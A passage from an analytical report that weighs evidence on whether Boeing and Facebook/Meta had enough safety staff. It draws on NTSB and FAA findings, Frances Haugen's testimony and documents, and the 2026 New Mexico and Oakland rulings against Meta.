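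The interviews give only limited support to claims that managers pushed workers too hard. Several people on the 737 production line mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none reported having to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared that reporting a problem would count against them.

The FAA was short of inspectors and information. It had five inspectors for the 737 production programme when the plane was in the factory. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton recorded 68 suspected violations, none of which specifically mentioned the instructions for removing parts. The FAA used a computer tool to plan these audits, but the inspectors did not know how it identified risks. The agency also usually destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. A separate audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, published in October 2024,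 found similar weaknesses. The FAA set out to hire more than 15 extra inspectors, though the NTSB's main recommendations concerned the FAA's records and planning.

### The regulator's audit, panel and penalty

The FAA began an audit of Boeing and Spirit within weeks of the blowout and limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month. Zurn noted that the FAA announced 97 alleged instances of noncompliance on 4 March 2024, including breaches of quality control. The NTSB reported that the problems on the 737 line included the handling and storage of parts. Mohawk's complaint also concerned the handling and storage of parts, but the audit doesn't confirm that Boeing hid anything.

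After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered a panel of outside experts to study Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and it thought that staff who raised concerns could still face retaliation. The NTSB found a similar problem at Renton. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a *safety management system*, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks, but none of the 15 production workers and managers whom investigators asked about it could explain what it was.

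In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million penalty for hundreds of violations at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Wichita, including some related to the door plug. Boeing paid in full the following January, but the payment became public only in September 2026, as *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of its authorised representatives to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards. In Boeing's 2016 survey, many representatives had reported feeling this kind of pressure. The penalty was tiny for a company of Boeing's size, but the FAA said it was the legal maximum. The limit on production, which the FAA did not lift until October 2025, probably hurt Boeing more.

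### The shareholders' and passengers' suits

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former directors and officers in Delaware on behalf of Boeing. The funds argued that the board had ignored dozens of warnings and approved production targets that the factories could not meet safely. An earlier shareholder suit over the MAX crashes had ended in a $237.5 million settlement and a new board committee on aerospace safety.

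Zurn dismissed the new case on 13 August 2026. Shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must normally first ask its directors to sue. The funds had not asked, so they had to show that the directors could not have considered such a request impartially. That depended largely on whether most of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith by knowingly neglecting their duty, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

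The funds devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings the board had received. Zurn held that many of these, such as reports about an inexperienced workforce, concerned ordinary business risks that directors may weigh as they see fit. Others, including reports of debris and poorly controlled tools, were not clearly connected to the blowout. The judge called the warnings "yellow flags" at most. The funds' claim about production targets also failed, partly because Boeing had repeatedly delayed increases in output.

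The funds' evidence about paperwork was stronger. In 2023 managers told directors that the number of cases in which employees wrongly certified work as complete had held steady since 2021 despite efforts to reduce it. Zurn saw this as a problem that management was working on, not one that required the board to step in. On removal records, directors had heard that the FAA had sent Boeing letters and notices, but the complaint did not show that they knew what these were about. The NTSB found that senior managers knew about the trouble with removals, but that does not contradict Zurn's conclusion, which had to rest on what the directors knew.

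The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether Boeing had enough inspectors or trained them properly. Zurn wrote that it seemed undisputed that poor manufacturing had caused the blowout. Zurn also set aside the complaint's accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers, without deciding whether they were true, because the funds had not alleged that the board knew about the retaliation. The funds had used a Delaware law to obtain many of Boeing's internal papers before suing, but the case never reached discovery. The safety committee from the earlier settlement had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, which made it difficult to argue that the board did not care about safety.

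Shareholders are also suing Boeing in federal court over what it told investors about safety. They lost an appeal in the Fourth Circuit on 4 August 2026, but the suit is still pending, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. ch-aviation reports that a federal appeals court ruled that investors can't pursue such claims against Boeing as a class. That ruling does not decide whether Boeing's statements were true.

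Passengers from the Alaska Airlines flight have brought more than a dozen suits in Washington state. Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* reports that the court has appointed a retired judge, Bruce Hilyer, to oversee discovery. The passengers want punitive damages. Law360's *Boeing Can't Avoid Punitives With HQ Move, Passengers Say* describes their argument that Illinois law allows such damages because executives at Boeing's former Chicago headquarters made the decisions that led to the blowout. To prove that, the passengers would have to trace the missing bolts to choices made at headquarters, which the NTSB did not try to do when it named the probable cause.

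## Frances Haugen's documents on Facebook's integrity staffing

Frances Haugen copied Facebook's internal documents before she left the company, so legislators and journalists could read its researchers' work without waiting for a lawsuit. The Alaska Airlines passengers, by contrast, need a court's help to see what Boeing's executives wrote to one another. Haugen's documents support much of what she said about how badly Facebook's safety systems performed, but her own testimony is the main evidence for her claim that particular teams had too few people.

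### What she copied and who received it

Morris (2021), in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare*, reports that Facebook recruited Haugen to a 200-person team that protected elections from interference. Facebook broke up this team, Civic Integrity, after the 2020 election. Haugen later joined a counter-espionage team that tracked governments using the platform to spy.

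Haugen secretly copied tens of thousands of documents, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC* (Popovich, 2022) reports that they filed two more in February 2022. Congress and the attorneys general of five states also received documents. The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021. A group of 17 American news organisations, including CBS News, then worked from copies with the names of Facebook's users and junior employees redacted.

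The redactions protected people, but they made it harder to tell who had written an estimate and whether it had reached Facebook's leaders. But Haugen had notes of briefings with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. She testified that in April 2020 he declined to remove part of the formula that ranked posts, although staff had told him that removing it would reduce hate speech and misinformation. This is good evidence of what he knew, but it concerns the product's design, not the size of the teams policing it.

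Securities law also shaped the complaints, because Haugen's lawyers had to argue that Facebook's public statements were false and that investors would have cared. Just Security's *SEC complaints fallout from the Facebook Files part 3* summarises all eight complaints, and none is mainly about headcount. The one that comes closest is about Facebook's weak coverage of languages other than English.

### What she saw and what she read

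Haugen spoke from experience about Civic Integrity and counter-espionage, but on most other subjects she was describing documents. According to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021), she told senators several times that she had not worked on children's safety and knew only the research that any employee could open. During the hearing, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone posted that she had "no direct knowledge of the topic", and Senator Marsha Blackburn read his message aloud.

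Stone was right, but Haugen had already said the same thing. His point weakens her explanations of the research on teenagers, but not the research itself, which Facebook's own staff had done. GBH's *Facebook's new whistleblower is renewing scrutiny of the social media giant* (2021) reports Facebook's other reply, that she and the press had taken the research out of context. This reply deserves more attention. Internal research found that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The company answered that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled with them said Instagram made things better rather than worse. Both statements could be accurate, and neither is about staffing. The later lawsuits against Meta examined the harm to children much more closely.

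Her claims about resources came with evidence of very uneven quality:

| Claim | Evidence | Date and author |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-espionage could handle only a third of its known cases | Haugen's testimony | Her time on the team, which ended in May 2021. She was its product manager |
| Managers told staff to accept too few resources | Haugen's testimony | Her time at Facebook. She named no manager |
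| English took 87 per cent of spending on misinformation | Haugen's memory of a Wall Street Journal report on the documents | She gave neither |
| Facebook acted on about 2 per cent, or under 5 per cent, of hate speech | Two internal documents quoted in an SEC complaint | CBS News gives neither |
| Facebook had no software to detect abuse in Hindi or Bengali | An internal record quoted in an SEC complaint | CBS News gives neither |
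| Facebook reviewed under 10 per cent of the posts it set aside from prominent accounts | An internal report quoted in an SEC complaint | Describes 2020. CBS News names no author |
| Facebook did too little to prevent violence in Myanmar | A public blog post by Facebook | 2018, by Alex Warofka, a product policy manager |

The Myanmar post is the only item whose author, rank and date are all clear, and Facebook had published it three years before Haugen came forward.

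### Too few people, or too little authority

Haugen's most specific claim about staffing was that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. Handling all of them would have taken a team three times as big, assuming capacity grows in proportion to staff. Looking harder for cases would have required even more people, because she expected even a basic detection tool to find many more. She thought the prospect of extra cases discouraged teams from building better tools. Understaffing could therefore make the problem look smaller than it was.

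She cited no document for the figure, though, and didn't say how many investigators or cases there were, or whether the neglected cases were serious. Most investigators have to leave minor cases alone, so a backlog doesn't prove that a team is too small. Her claim that Facebook also understaffed its counter-terrorism team is weaker, because she didn't work on that team. Haugen herself told senators it was unacceptable that Congress received no report of how many people did this work.

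Three weeks later she gave more detail to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. According to the committee's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), she said that while at Civic Integrity she had repeatedly warned that critical teams were understaffed, and was told that Facebook achieved "unimaginable things with far fewer resources than anyone would think possible". If she remembered this correctly, some managers knew of her concern and treated small teams as a virtue. She did not say how senior they were.

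Haugen also gave two explanations for the shortage. She told senators that Facebook had struggled for years to recruit enough people, that this left projects understaffed, and that the resulting scandals made hiring harder. Later in the hearing she said that a company making $40 billion a year could afford to solve its problems and was choosing not to. Both may be partly true, since a rich company that struggles to hire can raise its pay or take on fewer projects. But "starved" describes only a company that refuses to create the jobs, not one that can't fill them.

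Nobody disputed that Facebook had broken up Civic Integrity, but there was disagreement about how that affected the team's work. Senator Brian Schatz mentioned Facebook's reply that it had distributed the team's duties to other parts of the company. Haugen answered by describing her own group of seven product and programme managers, most of whom had come from Civic Integrity. Within about six months of the reorganisation, all seven had left the group over a six-week period, some for other jobs at Facebook. Facebook could therefore have moved the work instead of cutting it and still have lost people who knew how to do it. But seven people are too few to show how much expertise a team of 200 lost.

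Some of Haugen's evidence was about integrity teams' lack of authority, which more staff would not have fixed. She told the UK committee that a team might spend months on a change that cut misinformation by 10 per cent, and other employees might then undo it by adjusting the ranking system. She also said that one executive was responsible both for deciding what counted as harmful content and for keeping politicians happy, whereas at Twitter the teams doing these two jobs reported separately to the chief executive. Just Security describes internal records that support her, showing repeated concern that Facebook's policy and communications staff blocked changes that might hurt powerful politicians. NASA had made a similar mistake when it put safety offices under the managers whose work they checked.

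The best documentary evidence of a shortage of reviewers concerns XCheck, or "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent accounts special treatment. When one of these accounts seemed to break the rules, a person was supposed to check before Facebook acted. But according to the internal report on 2020, "we are not enforcing our policies and standards" for these users, because staff reviewed less than 10 per cent of the posts concerned. Stone had told the Wall Street Journal that the extra step existed so that Facebook could enforce its rules accurately, but with so few posts reviewed, the programme was plainly not working that way. Haugen said the company was unwilling to pay for enough reviewers. That is plausible, but the quoted passage doesn't explain the shortfall, and Facebook may also have been reluctant to punish famous people.

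### Money and languages

The figure of 87 per cent for English became one of Haugen's best-known. She introduced it with "I believe it's like", and added that only about 9 per cent of users spoke English. On those numbers, Facebook spent

(87 ÷ 9) ÷ (13 ÷ 91) ≈ 68

times as much on misinformation for each English speaker as for each other user. But her own complaint to the SEC, as Just Security summarises it, put the share of users who spoke another language at nearly two-thirds. If a third of users spoke English, the ratio drops to

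(87 ÷ 33.3) ÷ (13 ÷ 66.7) ≈ 13.

The gap is still large, but a fifth of the size. No senator asked about the discrepancy. Newspapers that had seen the documents described the 87 per cent as the share for the United States, which would explain the confusion, since Americans are a much smaller part of Facebook's users than English speakers are.

Equal spending per user would be an odd standard. Much of the cost of detecting abuse comes from building a *classifier*, software trained to recognise a particular kind of content in a particular language. A classifier costs about the same to build whether 10 million people speak the language or 500 million, so small languages should cost more per speaker. A company might also reasonably spend more where an election is close or violence is likely. Haugen argued that Facebook had identified the countries most at risk and still given them weaker protection.

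The internal records are more persuasive than the percentages because they describe particular failures. One describes posts comparing Muslims to pigs and dogs. According to that record, Facebook never caught much of this material because of "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers". Hindi and Bengali are among the most widely spoken languages in the world, so Facebook can't have left them out because they had too few speakers. A study of Afghanistan describes the rate of action against hate speech there as "worryingly low".

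Haugen added examples from memory. She said Facebook's safety systems covered two of six languages in Ethiopia, a country of about 100 million people, and that in one Arabic dialect the software had labelled 76 per cent of *counter*-terrorism content as terrorism. Facebook told the public that it supported 50 languages. She replied that most of them had only a fraction of the protection English had, and that the company had never published a list of which systems worked in which language. Such a list would have settled the question fairly quickly. Facebook told CBS News in a statement that it had invested heavily and that nobody had an exact solution to such problems, but this did not answer the point about Hindi and Bengali.

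### Three percentages for hate speech

Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found about 97 per cent before anyone reported it. Haugen said Facebook removed 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that hate speech had a *prevalence* of 0.05 per cent, meaning that it accounted for five in every 10,000 views of content. The three percentages are fractions of different things, so they can all be true.

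Suppose people publish a million posts on an invented network in one day, and those posts receive 100 million views. A thousand of the posts are hate speech, and together they receive 50,000 views. The company removes 40 of the hate speech posts. Its software found 39 of them, and a user reported the other.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed posts that software found first | 39 ÷ 40 | 97.5% |
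| Share of all hateful posts removed | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Prevalence, the share of views | 50,000 ÷ 100 million | 0.05% |

All three are correct. The 97.5 per cent is nearly useless for judging safety, because the company could raise it to 100 per cent by ignoring users' reports. Prevalence is arguably the best guide to what an ordinary user sees, since a hateful post that nobody reads does little harm. It also falls when a company shows a hateful post to fewer people without deleting it. Rosen said prevalence had fallen by about half in nine months and that Facebook's efforts explained most of the drop.

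However, prevalence is an average, and Haugen objected that a small minority of users saw most of the worst material. At Facebook she had founded a project that divided users into groups with similar interests. She told the UK committee that 4 per cent of such groups received 80 per cent of misinformation about Covid, and that hate speech followed the same pattern. If those groups contained 4 per cent of users, who looked at as many posts as everyone else, the prevalence of hate speech among them would be

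0.05% × 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 1%,

or 20 times the average. Facebook's low overall figure would then be true and still tell these users very little.

The SEC complaint was more about Facebook's honesty than its performance. According to Just Security, it cited Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed some 94 per cent of hate speech. That figure was far too high as a share of all hate speech if the internal estimates were even roughly right. Just Security also warned that the figures were hard to compare, because executives and researchers had framed them differently and the underlying documents were not public.

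A low removal rate doesn't show that Facebook had too few people, either. The researchers who estimated the rate at 2 per cent thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10 to 20 per cent in the short to medium term without "a major change in strategy". In the passage quoted, they did not ask for more staff. Haugen stated their forecast more strongly when she told senators that the company's systems would "likely never" catch more than 10 to 20 per cent, and she applied it to vaccine misinformation as well as hate speech.

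Haugen's favourite remedies needed few extra people. She wanted Facebook to make users open a link before sharing it, and to block one-click sharing of a post once two people in a row had reshared it. She said the limit on resharing would do as much good as Facebook's whole fact-checking programme, and would work in every language. If so, the number of reviewers Facebook needed depended heavily on how its product spread posts. A company that refuses to slow the spread needs a larger safety staff to achieve the same result, so Haugen could reasonably complain about both the design and the staffing. But this dependence on design also makes it very hard to say how many people would have been enough.

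### Forty thousand people and a team of seven

Facebook answered complaints about particular teams with company-wide totals. In a statement published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, its director of policy communications, Lena Pietsch, said the company had prepared for the 2020 election with more than 40 teams and over 35,000 people working on safety and security. In 2021 Facebook also put the total at about 40,000 people and said it had spent $13 billion on safety since 2016.

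Haugen's testimony doesn't contradict any of this. Civic Integrity's 200 people would have made up 0.5 per cent of a workforce of 40,000, so Facebook could have abolished all their jobs, hired 200 people elsewhere and reported the same total. The total also covers different kinds of work. It includes reviewers, many of them employed by outside contractors, who decide whether individual posts break the rules. Ten thousand more reviewers of English posts would not have given Facebook the staff to uncover a government's spying operation, which means connecting many accounts that may each look harmless, or to build a Bengali classifier, which needs engineers and people who read Bengali.

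The total of tens of thousands of workers is evidence that Facebook had a serious safety function. It supports Pietsch, who called it "just not true" that the company did nothing. Haugen made a narrower claim about a few specialised teams and many neglected languages. To answer it, Facebook would have had to publish headcounts by team and by language over time.

The spending figures are no more helpful. Facebook's $13 billion over five years averages about $2.6 billion a year, though it probably spent less at the start and more at the end. Haugen told the UK committee that it didn't matter whether Facebook was spending $14 billion a year on safety, because the real question was whether it should be spending $25 billion. Later in the session she put the spending at $4 billion, then at $14 billion again. She was right that a large budget can still be too small, but she offered no way of working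 out the right one, and her $14 billion figure was about five times Facebook's annual average.

### What the hearings tested

Senators received Haugen warmly, and Ed Markey called her a "21st century American hero". Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had testified five days earlier, so senators could compare the two accounts but never heard the witnesses answer each other. Haugen said her team could handle only a third of its cases, and Blackburn then returned to children's data. When Haugen called the understaffing a national security issue, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, suggested that it might deserve another hearing.

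The senators had some evidence that came from neither Haugen nor Facebook. Blumenthal's office had set up an Instagram account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl and followed a few accounts about dieting and eating disorders. Within a day, he said, Instagram was flooding the girl's account with material that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. Senator Mike Lee described a test in which the Technology Transparency Project, a campaign group, submitted advertisements aimed at teenagers, including one for a party with prescription drugs. Facebook approved them, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. These tests showed that Facebook's safeguards had failed. Haugen thought it very possible that no human had looked at the advertisements, but she was guessing, since she had not worked on the approval system.

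The UK committee asked more about Facebook's internal workings, including whom an employee could tell about a danger. It was also careless with numbers. One member, John Nicolson, said he had just been told by text message that Facebook removed 10 to 20 per cent of disinformation. In the document that CBS News quoted, 10 to 20 per cent was a forecast of the most that Facebook could soon achieve against hate speech. Nobody corrected him, and nobody questioned the $14 billion figure.

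Three days later the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill questioned Davis and a colleague, Chris Yiu. The committee considered more than 230 written submissions and heard over 50 witnesses before it reported that December, according to *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee* (Perrin, Woods and Walsh, 2021). Its inquiry was far broader than the Senate's single morning with Haugen, but its job was to improve the draft bill, which it could do without deciding whether Facebook's teams were too small. Nobody at either of Haugen's appearances asked her how many people worked on counter-espionage, or how many she thought it needed.

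## What later litigation established about Facebook and Meta

The states that sued Meta could demand records that Haugen had never copied, including some that employees wrote after she left. The clearest staffing record to emerge concerns child safety, which she never worked on. In 2026 Meta lost two cases in New Mexico and settled with 47 other states, but no judge or jury decided whether any of its safety teams was too small.

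### From the leak to discovery

After the Wall Street Journal's 2021 stories, attorneys general from eight states led an investigation of Meta. PBS News reports that 29 states then sued the company in federal court in 2023. They accused it of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states.

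Lawyers in discovery could request executives' emails and documents from any year, while Haugen could copy only what her employee account let her open. The evidence in New Mexico's child safety case included an August 2022 presentation on teenagers' late-night use of Instagram and a June 2023 presentation with the line "Teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". Both date from after Haugen left, so she could not have copied them. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid cited both in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

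The leak did not start all of this litigation. New Mexico began its child safety investigation in 2023, according to JURIST, and its investigators gathered their own evidence by setting up fake profiles of children. The state's other case, about Facebook's public statements, is probably older than the leak. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) lists it as case number 132 of 2021. In 2023 the same court had reached case number 2,838 by 5 December, so 132 suggests a filing in January 2021, about eight months before the Journal's first story.

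### The 45 jobs

In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, emailed Mark Zuckerberg to ask for 45 more people to work on child-safety problems, including bullying, harassment and self-harm. Clegg wrote that the work had become "increasingly urgent". Two other senior executives, Chris Cox and Sheryl Sandberg, supported the request. In November Clegg asked for fewer people and noted that his first proposal "was not funded". Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024) reports that Congress, not a court, released the emails.

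Haugen never offered a staffing fact this precise. The emails show how many people a senior executive wanted, when he asked, whom he asked and what happened. They also bear on her two explanations for understaffing, that Facebook couldn't hire enough people and that it chose not to. In this case nobody had trouble filling the jobs, because Facebook never created them. Nor was money a likely obstacle. If each person had cost an assumed $500,000 a year, the total would have been

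45 × $500,000 = $22.5 million,

or about 0.06 per cent of the $40 billion that Haugen said the company made annually.

The emails prove less than the headlines suggest. Congress released no reply from Zuckerberg, so the evidence that he refused is Clegg's later remark, which gives no reason. The request alone doesn't show whether 45 more people would have doubled the team or barely changed it. Clegg also argued "from a policy perspective" and pointed to pressure from politicians in several countries, which doesn't show that dangerous cases were going unread. The emails are strong evidence that Facebook's leaders knew of a request for more child safety staff and did not fund it. They are weaker evidence that the team was too small, and they provide no evidence about counter-espionage.

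In another email, sent after the Journal reported on Instagram's effect on teenage girls, Zuckerberg suggested to Sandberg and Clegg that the company might do less research into how its products harmed people. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports that he cited Apple as a company that did not seem to study such things. The email became public when it was unsealed years later. It shows Meta's chief executive treating safety research as a liability once outsiders could read it, but it doesn't establish that Meta cut any researcher's job.

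### Arturo Béjar's testimony

Arturo Béjar testified in New Mexico's child safety trial on 10 February 2026. He had been the senior director of engineering in charge of Meta's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015, and he advised Instagram's well-being team as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said he had seen first-hand that Instagram served sexualised content to young people.

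Béjar told the jury that Instagram was "very good at connecting people with interests", and that this worked just as well for an adult interested in little girls. Internal records support his testimony. In June 2019 Meta's staff tested Instagram's recommendations and reported that 26 per cent of the people it suggested to "Groomers" were teenagers. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Biedscheid cited these records directly after Béjar's testimony.

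Béjar also described Meta's public reports on the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. Another witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these reports measured how well Meta could detect problems, not how often users encountered them. Biedscheid found that the reports did not give the public adequate information about the risks to young users.

The judge relied on Béjar for how the product worked and what Meta disclosed. He made no finding in the 201 numbered paragraphs of his decision about how many people Meta employed on safety. Béjar may have told the jury more about staffing than the judge needed to repeat, but juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear from the verdict whether that testimony influenced the jurors.

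### The March verdicts

The New Mexico jury heard evidence for seven weeks and gave its verdict on 24 March 2026. It found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The judge had told jurors to count anyone under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. An average of 180,116 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024, and the jury's figure equals about 42 per cent of that average. The comparison is rough, since individual teenagers started and stopped using Instagram over those years and the case also covered Facebook.

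Meta argued that teenagers often tried to get around its age checks and other safety tools, but the jury decided that the company had misled many teenagers or their parents about the dangers. The jury could have reached that verdict regardless of how many safety staff Meta employed.

A Los Angeles jury also found against Meta that month, in a personal-injury suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes. The jurors had to decide whether the design of the products had harmed one person, which is even further from whether Meta had enough people working on safety.

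### The nuisance judgment in August

In May Biedscheid heard the rest of New Mexico's child safety case without a jury. The state claimed that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as public health or safety. On 6 August he agreed, finding that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address it.

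Meta's expert witnesses said that studies had not definitively established that social media harms mental health. The company also blamed other causes and relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Biedscheid thought the experts had looked at too little of the evidence, and ruled that Section 230 did not apply because the state was attacking the design of the platforms. But he accepted that other social media companies shared the blame and reduced the fund accordingly. He also limited it to five years instead of the 15 that the state's expert had proposed.

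The cause of harm that Biedscheid found was not a shortage of safety staff. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. A causal claim about resources would require a different comparison, between Meta as it was and Meta with more safety staff, and the judge did not need that comparison to reach his decision.

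He came closest to a finding about resources when he dealt with Meta's reports of suspected child abuse images. Meta sends these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to investigators. It sent many without anyone at the company looking at the images first. This saved its reviewers time, but police then needed a warrant to open the reports, which took up the time of detectives and judges. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's internet crimes unit, testified that about 75 per cent of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant, a higher rate than for any other platform. Talley called most of them "junk tips".

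Meta argued, in effect, that the shortage of police was a separate cause of the exploitation. Biedscheid replied that the company "cannot outsource the consequences" of problems on its platforms. He ordered Meta to have a person check every report of new abuse images involving New Mexico users before sending it. A person must also review reports of child sexual exploitation from users within 48 hours, and Meta must improve its detection of new abuse images by at least 5 per cent over the five years.

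These findings establish that Meta did too little human review, but not whether it lacked the people or preferred to rely on software. The orders supply a standard from outside the dispute, which Haugen's complaints about understaffing lacked. If Meta's reviewers can't get through the reports within 48 hours, it has too few of them or is using them badly. Biedscheid let the company decide how many people that takes.

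He rejected the state's request for an independent monitor because its plan for one was "extremely vague", and he declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of constitutional free speech protections. He also acknowledged that Meta had made significant improvements for teenagers while the case was under way. About three-quarters of the fund, $420 million, will pay for treatment. The company said the next day that it would appeal, according to *New Mexico wins $942M against Meta over child exploitation*. The figure in that title combines the fund and the jury's penalty.

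### The Oakland settlement

The 29 states' federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and lasted about a week. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reported that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion. Scripps News later gave the total as $18 billion. The lower figure is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

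Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying the day before and defended the company's record on child safety. The states had expected Zuckerberg to testify after him, but because of the settlement, the Oakland jurors never heard him explain, for instance, why nobody had funded Clegg's 45 jobs.

Meta promised a daily limit on children's time on its platforms, no notifications during school hours, better age checks and stronger parental controls. These product changes may well do more for children than a larger safety team would, but they don't address whether Meta's staffing is adequate.

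The states that signed the settlement also released Meta from future liability over an older scandal, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The political consulting firm had obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz and used it to target advertising in the 2016 American election. New Mexico did not sign the settlement and took its own case to trial the following month.

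### Twenty-six false statements

This second New Mexico trial came closest to Haugen's work at Facebook. Jurors in Santa Fe considered public statements by Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other executives on five subjects: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation the company had promised after Cambridge Analytica. On 25 September they found wilful violations on all five, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026).

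Schuettler's account of the verdict seems to conflict with this. She reported that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid. Both accounts can be right. The jury sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions. It had 29 public statements before it and found 26 of them deceptive. The other five questions were probably whether Facebook had taken grossly unfair advantage of people's ignorance on each of the five subjects, and Hendricks reports that the jury answered yes every time. That gives

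26 + 5 = 31,

and leaves three statements on which the state lost. These were probably the claims about removing harmful content.

If so, the state may have lost on the subject closest to Haugen's figures for how much hate speech Facebook removed. The jury did find that Facebook made a wilfully deceptive statement about hate speech, but that doesn't mean it accepted her estimate of 3 to 5 per cent.

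The jury's finding on equal enforcement fits her documents better. The state argued that Facebook favoured certain accounts, and the internal report on XCheck had described how rarely staff reviewed posts from prominent users. The finding supports the broader complaint that Facebook told the public its rules applied equally when they did not. The jury did not have to decide why staff reviewed so few of those posts.

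Facebook's lawyers told the jury that the state's evidence was out of date and that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering material. They also said that Facebook had changed its policies since 2021 and now removed 99 per cent of content that broke its rules. If Facebook was removing 99 per cent of all such content, the rate was much higher than its researchers had estimated in the documents Haugen copied. But the figure may instead be the share of removed content that software found first, which is little better than the 97 per cent Facebook reported for hate speech in 2021.

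### The $25 billion penalty

The size of the penalty came largely from the way the jury counted. On some questions it treated each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents as a separate violation, whether or not they used Facebook. The total for deceptive statements was 43,899,720, and at the legal maximum the penalty would have been

43,899,720 × $5,000 ≈ $219.5 billion.

On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 for each violation. That is still five times the fine the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, imposed on Facebook in 2019. Interest of 15 per cent a year adds roughly $10.3 million a day until Meta pays.

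Mathew's reasons are better evidence of Meta's conduct than the amount is. Hendricks (2026), in *No corporation is too powerful*, reports that the judge found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. This supports two common insider claims, that leaders knew of a problem and that they misled outsiders. Facebook may have notified users about so few apps partly because it lacked the staff to investigate thousands of them, or partly because it was reluctant to tell users. The figure is consistent with either explanation.

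Meta had asked for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion. The company's lawyer, Matthew Nicholson, argued that a huge fine would be unconstitutional and that the jury had not found that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News (2026). Meta also says the law doesn't cover people who weren't using Facebook at the time. These are serious objections to the amount, and an appeal court could sharply cut the number of violations without finding that any of the statements were true. After the ruling, Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said the company was confident of winning on appeal. Mathew has not yet decided whether to order changes to Meta's conduct, including the independent monitor the state wants. The state's attorney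 general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years.

### Investors and the securities regulator

Haugen filed her formal complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appears never to have charged Facebook over them. The lack of charges is poor evidence that she was wrong, because the commission usually keeps its investigations confidential and may decline a case for many reasons, such as doubt that investors lost money.

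In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued Facebook on behalf of the state's public employees' pension fund, alleging that the company had misled shareholders about the harm its products did and that its share price fell when the truth came out. To win such a case, a fund has to prove that particular statements were false and that they cost investors money. The size of a safety team would matter only if Facebook had misdescribed it or had hidden a shortage that made its other statements misleading. No court appears to have made a finding on Haugen's staffing claims in such a suit.

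### Where Haugen's resource claims stand

None of Haugen's claims about resources has been proved at trial. The table separates the claims that internal records support from those that still depend on her word.

| Haugen's claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-espionage could handle only a third of its known cases | Never tested | Her testimony remains the only evidence |
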